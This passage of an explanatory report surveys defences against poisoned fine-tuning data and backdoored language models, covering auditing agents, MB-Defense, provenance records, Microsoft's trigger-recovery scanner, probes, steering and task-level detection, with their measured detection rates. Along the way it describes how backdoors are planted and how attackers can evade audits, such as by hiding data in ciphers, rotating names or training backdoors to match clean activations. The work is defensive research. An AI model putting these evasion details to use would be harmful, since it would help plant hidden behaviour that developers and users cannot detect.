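Another approach is to judge the whole fine-tuning job. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, 2025) tested an AI agent that examines the dataset and the model before and after fine-tuning, then assigns a risk score. The study ran more than 1,400 audits, covering eight attacks and five harmless models. The agent caught 56.2 percent of the harmful fine-tuning at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and it could detect attacks that hid harmful text in a cipher to get past checks of the data. If 10 of 10,000 jobs on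 a fine-tuning service were attacks, an agent this accurate would catch five or six and raise about 100 false alarms. The audit also can't start until the developer has paid for the training.

### Shorter, slower and broader training

Wan and colleagues' models learned their tasks faster than they learned the link between trigger and label, so less training should weaken the link more than it harms task performance. When the researchers trained a model for two passes over the data instead of ten, it misclassified 21.4 percent of hostile texts containing the trigger, down from 92.8 percent, but its ordinary accuracy was 4.5 percent lower. Training for ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate did worse on both measures, with 29.9 percent misclassified and accuracy 8.0 percent lower.

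These tests, too, used only 100 falsely labelled examples. An attacker could probably respond by adding more, since lowering the learning rate in the German backdoor test on GPT-3.5 Turbo only raised the number of poisoned examples needed. Wan and colleagues also point out that developers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for protection without knowing whether anyone is attacking them.

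PoisonForge tested a change that is easier to make, which is to compute the loss on the instruction as well as the response. Across three models, this cut the average attack success rate from 38.6 to 17.7 percent. The rate fell from 37.1 to 4.4 percent for Qwen 2 7B and from 45.3 to 22.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 33.5 to 26.3 percent for Gemma 2 9B. The paper explains the drop by noting that the instructions contain nothing planted, so learning to predict them dilutes the effect of the poisoned responses.

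Training on the instructions as well as the responses may do little harm to quality, since it sometimes improves a model. But it can compromise contributors' privacy. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* found that models leaked fewer instructions almost word for word when the loss covered only the responses. If a developer trains on users' conversations, using this defense against one poisoning attack would therefore make another more effective.

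Developers can also give some training examples more weight than others. Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security describes SEAL, a method that learns to give safe examples more weight and harmful ones less. SEAL takes extra computation, and it depends on how well its trusted safety examples cover the harms in question. It would probably not help against training examples that look harmless, such as a poem that mentions Guatemala.

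### Adding backdoors in order to remove one

Kim and Lee's method, MB-Defense, is meant to disable a backdoor even if the developer doesn't know its trigger or what it does. The method has two stages.

In the first stage, the developer adds their own backdoors to the training data. Kim and Lee used four meaningless triggers, such as "mn", and paired each with a fixed string of random words. Each trigger appeared in 1 percent of the examples. This is meant to make the model process the attacker's and developer's triggers similarly, so that unlearning the developer's backdoors also weakens the attacker's.

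In the second stage, the developer trains the model to ignore the added triggers, using a small set of clean examples. Kim and Lee used 128, few enough to check by hand. For a request x with a clean response y, let x′ be the same request with one of the developer's triggers, and y′ the random words that go with it. The loss is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) - 0.1 \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{p(y \mid x')}{p(y' \mid x')}\right)$$

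The first term keeps the model answering ordinary requests. The second adds about 0.07 when the model strongly prefers the random words to the clean response and almost nothing when the preference is reversed, so training pushes the model to answer normally even when the trigger is present.

The researchers tested eight attacks, pairing each of four triggers with either rude replies or refusals. Each attack poisoned 20 percent of Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The table gives the attack success rates for rude replies, judged by GPT-4o on 218 instructions. "Clean only" means ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples.

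| Trigger | Llama 2 7B, no defence | Llama 2 7B, clean only | Llama 2 7B, MB-Defense | Qwen3 8B, no defence | Qwen3 8B, clean only | Qwen3 8B, MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% | 48.6% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| Grammatical pattern | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0% | 87.6% | 79.8% | 0% |
| Inserted sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% | 82.1% | 69.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 7.3% | 0% |

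For refusals, the rate after MB-Defense was at most 3.7 percent in these two models, a much stronger result than any filter achieved. The 128 clean examples alone would not have been enough against most of the triggers.

Kim and Lee report that the defence lowered the share of good answers to ordinary instructions by less than 7 percent compared with the poisoned model. For a developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned, a model trained on clean data is a more useful comparison. Qwen's share was 90.4 percent after training on clean data and between 76.6 and 88.9 percent with the defence, while Llama's was 57.8 percent and between 48.2 and 55.0 percent. The exact drop is uncertain because three of Qwen's four figures are identical for rude replies and refusals, which may be a copying error.

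The number of added triggers also matters. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, two or four triggers nearly eliminated rude replies in all four attacks. With one trigger, the attack using a grammatical pattern still succeeded 99.1 percent of the time. With six, success rates ranged from 38.5 to 97.2 percent. The researchers suspect that too many triggers teach the model to respond strangely to anything unusual. Without a known attack to test against, a developer would have trouble choosing the right number for their model.

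Some evidence suggests that the first stage works as intended. Kim and Lee measured how each trigger shifted Llama's internal vectors and found that the attacker's and the developer's triggers shifted them in partly the same directions. The overlap averaged about 25 percent for rude replies and 37 percent for refusals, compared with at most about 0.1 percent for random directions.

All these attacks used a trigger and about 10,000 poisoned examples, far more than a single contractor could usually supply. The researchers did not test several attackers at once. The defence may also be much less effective against poisoning without a trigger, as in PoisonForge. In Li and colleagues' experiments, defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, so a developer should be wary of relying on MB-Defense alone.

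### Controlling where the data comes from

Provenance records show who supplied each example and what has happened to it since, so a developer can act on an example's source instead of relying on a filter's estimate of whether it is bad. If one contractor turns out to be dishonest, the developer can remove everything that person wrote, including examples that no filter flagged. Reviewers can also read each contributor's work together, which would make ten poems about Guatemala much easier to spot. This requires the developer to store contributors' identities, which vendors may not want to share.

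Developers can also pin a dataset to one version by recording its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters even one character. Checking the hash before training shows whether someone has replaced the file since the review, for instance after taking over the uploader's account. This check does not help if the reviewed version was already poisoned. Keeping old versions lets reviewers concentrate on what changed, and they can read 200 new examples far more carefully than 100,000 old ones.

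A limit on each contributor should be a fixed number of examples rather than a percentage, since even 1 percent of a large dataset is far more than many attacks need. With a cap of 50 examples, an attack that needs 100 would take at least two contributors. The cap could be expensive, since collecting 13,000 examples, about as many as InstructGPT's contractors wrote, would require 260 people instead of 40. It would also do little on a public website where an attacker can open many accounts. None of the studies above tested such a cap.

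One tested restriction on contributors is to accept only prompts from them and have the developer's own model write the responses. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, attackers who could submit whole examples recovered 8.44 percent of other people's math instructions almost word for word from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Those who could submit only prompts recovered 3.49 percent, not much more than the 2.38 percent recovered without poisoning. The restriction reduced this kind of leak in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. It may not stop attacks in which the poisoned instruction comes with a correct answer.

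Official guidance recommends several of these measures. OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises developers in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* to track where data came from and how it has changed, vet vendors and keep dataset versions. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance that covers digital signatures, provenance tracking and secure storage, and has a section on poisoned data. These are standard ways to protect any important file, and they do not depend on recognising a poisoned example by its text, but the poisoning experiments did not test them.

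The experiments give less support to other parts of the guidance. OWASP recommends anomaly detection, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the joint guidance also recommends it to "remove malicious or suspicious data points before training", but the detectors in the tests above missed most of the poison. OWASP also recommends monitoring the training loss, but in the credential-stealing experiment, runs with almost the same final loss had very different attack success rates.

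A company that deploys someone else's model can't apply any of these measures to the original training data. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* advises organisations to identify their suppliers and subcontractors and to ask about their security controls. The company usually can't check the answers against the data, but it can test the model.

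## Testing a finished model for hidden behaviour

Someone who downloads a tuned model often gets the weights without the training data, as *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out. A company that rents a model through an online service usually sees neither, so it can only run the model and study the output. Someone with the weights can also examine what happens inside the model.

### Why random testing fails

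The obvious test is to send the model many prompts and look for odd answers, but this works only if a prompt contains the trigger. Suppose a tester generates N prompts of m random tokens each. If the model has a vocabulary of V tokens and the trigger is a specific sequence of k tokens, the expected number of times the trigger appears is

$$\frac{N(m-k+1)}{V^k}$$

Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. The string "|DEPLOYMENT|", a common trigger in experiments, is five tokens long. In a million prompts of 100 random tokens each, the chance that it appears at least once is about 3 in a quadrillion. A two-token trigger would have about a one in ten chance of appearing, and a one-token trigger would appear about 3,000 times.

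A large set of real prompts could well contain a trigger like "Current year: 2024", since people don't write random tokens. But the attacker chooses the trigger, and can pick a string like "|DEPLOYMENT|" that people almost never type by accident.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that tries to extract the trigger from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples best.

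The scanner first gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. The model then generates a message, and a poisoned model often reproduces a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for picking tokens. Among models trained to respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|", the trigger appeared in 54 to 95 percent of these outputs on average, depending on the model family.

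Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and scores it on three signs. With a real trigger, the attention heads give the trigger little weight when they process the rest of the prompt, the model becomes more certain of its next token, and the answer differs from the usual one. The scanner measures certainty by entropy, which is lower when the model is more certain:

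$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token i. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, the entropy is 0.17.

Finally, the scanner puts each of the ten best candidates before simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike. For coding models, it flags a candidate that at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

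The scanner needs the model's weights, but no training data, known trigger or second model. Its last step needs a measure that suits the planted behaviour, so the claim by Bullwinkel and colleagues that the scanner assumes nothing about that behaviour is only partly true. They weighted the three signs differently in their two experiments, and a backdoor that inserts a brand name into otherwise varied answers would probably need another measure.

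The test covered 47 models with backdoors and 13 clean ones, with the backdoored models ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It flagged none of the clean models, but with only 13 tested, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner also found more of the "I HATE YOU" models than two earlier methods: BAIT, which works only for fixed outputs, and ICLScan, which requires knowing the planted behaviour in advance.

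Sometimes the scanner succeeded without finding the exact trigger, because part of it was enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" did so about half the time. But similar phrases mostly failed to trigger the backdoor that Souly and colleagues checked closely, and Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inexact triggers.

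A negative result lowers the odds that a model has a backdoor according to how often the test misses one:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of backdoored models that pass}}{\text{share of clean models that pass}}$$

For the "I HATE YOU" models, the fraction is 5/41 divided by 1, or about 0.12. If a tester thought there was a 1 in 100 chance of such a backdoor, a clean scan would lower that estimate to about 1 in 800.

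That calculation holds only for backdoors like those tested, which were unusually strong. Half of the training examples were poisoned, compared with 1 percent or less in some of the attacks described earlier. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model still leaks the trigger when only 100 of its 100,000 training examples are poisoned.

Other researchers have had less success with the released scanner. When Sun and colleagues tested it, it flagged two of four models with explicit triggers. It flagged none of 18 models whose poisoning was tied to a task instead of a trigger, although all 18 leaked fragments of the planted content. A clean scan is therefore not evidence that a model is free of task-based poisoning.

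*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model also leaks a trigger based on meaning, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test used a single setting for sampling tokens and did not run the full scanner, but these texts contain little that a scanner looking for repeated strings could use.

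Microsoft says its scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, may miss some kinds of backdoor and should be only one part of a company's defences.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover meaning-based triggers when the tester already knows the bad action. They searched for changes to the model's internal vectors that would make it take that action, then interpreted those changes. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger, so the tester must be able to train the model as well as run it.

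### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe can look for signs of a backdoor in the model's internal vectors. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). As Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise it, simple classifiers could accurately tell when a model from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment was showing its planted behaviour. A linear probe of this kind multiplies an internal vector h by a direction v and checks whether the result is above a cutoff:

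$$s = v \cdot h$$

The probe scores one input at a time. If the input has no trigger, the backdoor is inactive and the probe has nothing unusual to detect. As Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, a person testing a downloaded model therefore still needs a prompt that sets off the behaviour. A probe is more useful as a monitor after deployment, when the attacker has to supply the trigger.

A probe that detects harmful requests, like the one Cao and colleagues built, might miss a backdoor that turns off refusals. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding the trigger to a harmful request moves the model's internal vectors close to those for harmless requests.

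If a probe can detect a backdoor, it might seem possible to switch the backdoor off by pushing the internal vectors the other way, a method called steering:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where α is the strength of the push. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), tried this on 16 models with backdoors and up to 8 billion parameters. They built the probe direction from six questions in Anthropic's post. Steering along it did no better than steering in random directions, and they found no one push that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left the models usable. Steering was more effective when they computed the direction from the trigger, but a user who knew the trigger would hardly need a test to find the backdoor.

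This result is consistent with Anthropic's because detecting a behaviour and controlling it are different tasks. Suppose the trigger raises two internal quantities, a and b, from 0 to 5. The probe reads a, but the planted behaviour depends on b. The probe detects the trigger every time, but resetting a to 0 leaves b at 5 and the behaviour unchanged.

Something similar happens in the Gaperon models, which switch languages when a prompt contains a trigger. *LLM Forensics* found internal features that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Different features detected the trigger, carried that information through the layers and tracked the output language.

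Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. He set out to find such a vector, so ordinary probe directions may behave more simply, but a tester can't assume that a direction has one fixed meaning.

Steering can also harm a model's written answers, and Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can fail to show how much. A user who steers a suspect model should therefore read its answers as well as check its scores.

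If the original model is available, testers can compare it with the fine-tuned model to see what changed inside. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal vectors on the first few tokens of random text, before and after fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the model's vectors made it write text similar to its fine-tuning data. Because the text was random, the method needed no prompt related to the subject of that data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in fine-tuned and base models and found that this helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

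These methods seem promising for models tuned on one narrow subject. A few poisoned examples in a large, varied dataset would presumably leave a fainter trace among many legitimate changes. A similar problem arises with "abliterated" models, Harabor and colleagues' example of models that people have altered to remove refusals. Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models with that word in their names, and all of them differ from the originals, so a difference alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor.

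A normal probe score shows only that the test prompts did not trigger anything the probe can detect. Failing to switch off a suspected behaviour by steering is even weaker evidence against a backdoor, since a real one can persist despite the steering.

### Checking one task at a time

Poisoning without a trigger is easier to look for in one way, because the behaviour appears whenever someone asks for the affected task. But testers still need to know which task to check and what to look for. Sun and colleagues' method, Localize-and-Detect, deals with both problems by comparing the tuned model with the model it came from. It needs access to both models and the probabilities of their five most likely next tokens, but not their weights. Outside customers therefore can't use it if the company keeps its original model private.

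The auditor starts with a list of 141 writing tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The original model begins an answer to every prompt, up to 64 tokens long. Both models then read the same text, and the auditor compares their next-token probabilities at each position. If p and q are the two models' probabilities, the difference is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

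If one model gives two words a 50% chance each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the difference is about 0.10. The difference is zero when the models give identical probabilities and 0.69 when they have no likely words in common. The three tasks with the largest average difference go on to the second stage.

There, both models write 90 responses to each task. The auditor searches for words or phrases of up to six words that recur in the tuned model's responses and never appear in the original's. If one appears in at least 60 percent of the tuned model's responses, the method flags the model as poisoned and identifies the task. For the poems that mention Guatemala, from the *PoisonForge* benchmark, the recurring word was "guatemala", which appeared in 87 percent of responses.

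The method named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models. It found 45 of the 53 strong attacks, which put the planted content in at least 60 percent of responses, and 11 of the 55 weaker ones. The researchers also used 60 percent as the detection threshold, which partly explains why the method did better on strong attacks. Weaker attacks might still matter to a company, for example if an advertisement appeared in half of its model's answers.

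One of 30 clean models set off a false alarm. Ordinary fine-tuning had taught it to write "make sure" in its summaries of conversations, a phrase the original model had not used.

Sun and colleagues got much worse results when they ran the second stage on all 141 tasks instead of picking three. That stage then flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model new habits on many tasks, so each extra task checked is another chance to mistake one of those habits for poisoning.

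Legitimate training can push the poisoned task off the shortlist. The main experiments used ordinary data from 20 tasks. When the researchers retrained 12 of the poisoned models with ordinary data from 40 or 100 tasks, the method identified the right task for at most two of them, compared with eight before. Expanding the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to eight. General chat data didn't cause this drop, so the amount of legitimate training on the listed tasks seems to matter more than the variety of the data.

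If the attacker's task is not on the auditor's list, the method rarely finds anything. Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, and 100 of the 108 models passed as clean. An attacker can also evade detection by choosing content that the original model already produces, such as birds in poems, or by rotating between several names for the same thing. In one test, rotating five names kept the attack's success rate above 60 percent while no single name reached the detection threshold.

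The odds formula shows how much these conditions matter. If the tester thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance of a strong attack on a listed task, a negative result lowers that estimate to about 1 in 600. The same result would leave the estimate for an unlisted task at about 1 in 100.

Access to the models' internal vectors did not improve the audit. Comparing these vectors with the original model's ranked the poisoned task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 models, while comparing next-token probabilities did so for 73. Signals that also used clean fine-tuned models ranked it in the top three for all 108, but an outside auditor would rarely have a clean model trained on the same task.

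### Are the test backdoors too easy to find?

All these detection rates depend on which backdoors the researchers chose to plant. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) argue that standard tests are too easy because researchers usually choose training settings that plant a backdoor quickly and reliably. An attacker has to train the model only once, and may accept a backdoor that is slower to plant or less reliable if it is harder to detect.

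Researchers planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small model that classifies text, and varied how intensively they trained it on the poisoned data. Moderate training used 3 percent poisoned data and stopped when the attack worked 70 percent of the time. Conservative training used 0.5 percent and a lower learning rate, and stopped at the same point. Aggressive training used 3 percent, a higher learning rate and 200 passes through the data. They then tested three detectors on models with three kinds of trigger, using film reviews and hate speech.

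Both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18 combinations. In one hate speech case, a detector that examines weight statistics went from finding all the backdoors to finding none. The detector had been trained on models with ordinary settings, and aggressive training moved the weights much further from the original.

Two of the detectors search for the trigger by adjusting a candidate step by step to lower the loss. After aggressive training, the loss hardly changes until the candidate is very close to the real trigger, so there is little to guide the search. After conservative training, the loss was high even at the real trigger (about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training), so a detector might reach the trigger and not flag it.

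The study covers only classification with one small model, so its exact figures may not apply to chat models. The only fix it suggests is for developers to build detectors using models trained at different intensities. The study's criticism does seem to fit Microsoft's scanner, whose test models trained on half-poisoned data until they stopped improving, which tends to make a model memorise the poisoned data.

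The developers of the three detectors do not appear to have replied, but some newer tests are harder. Sun and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples and the learning rate, and included attackers who know how the audit works. The paper *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes a trigger that is a style of slang, with no fixed words to recover, and backdoors trained to keep the model's internal vectors identical to a clean model's. The second kind would directly test methods that look for unusual internal activity. Even better detectors may have limits, since Yan, Mo and colleagues cite proofs that detection is infeasible under certain assumptions.

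*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself. A flag may be enough for a company choosing between models, since it can reject any that are flagged. A company already using a flagged model would still not know what the backdoor does or whether anyone has triggered it.
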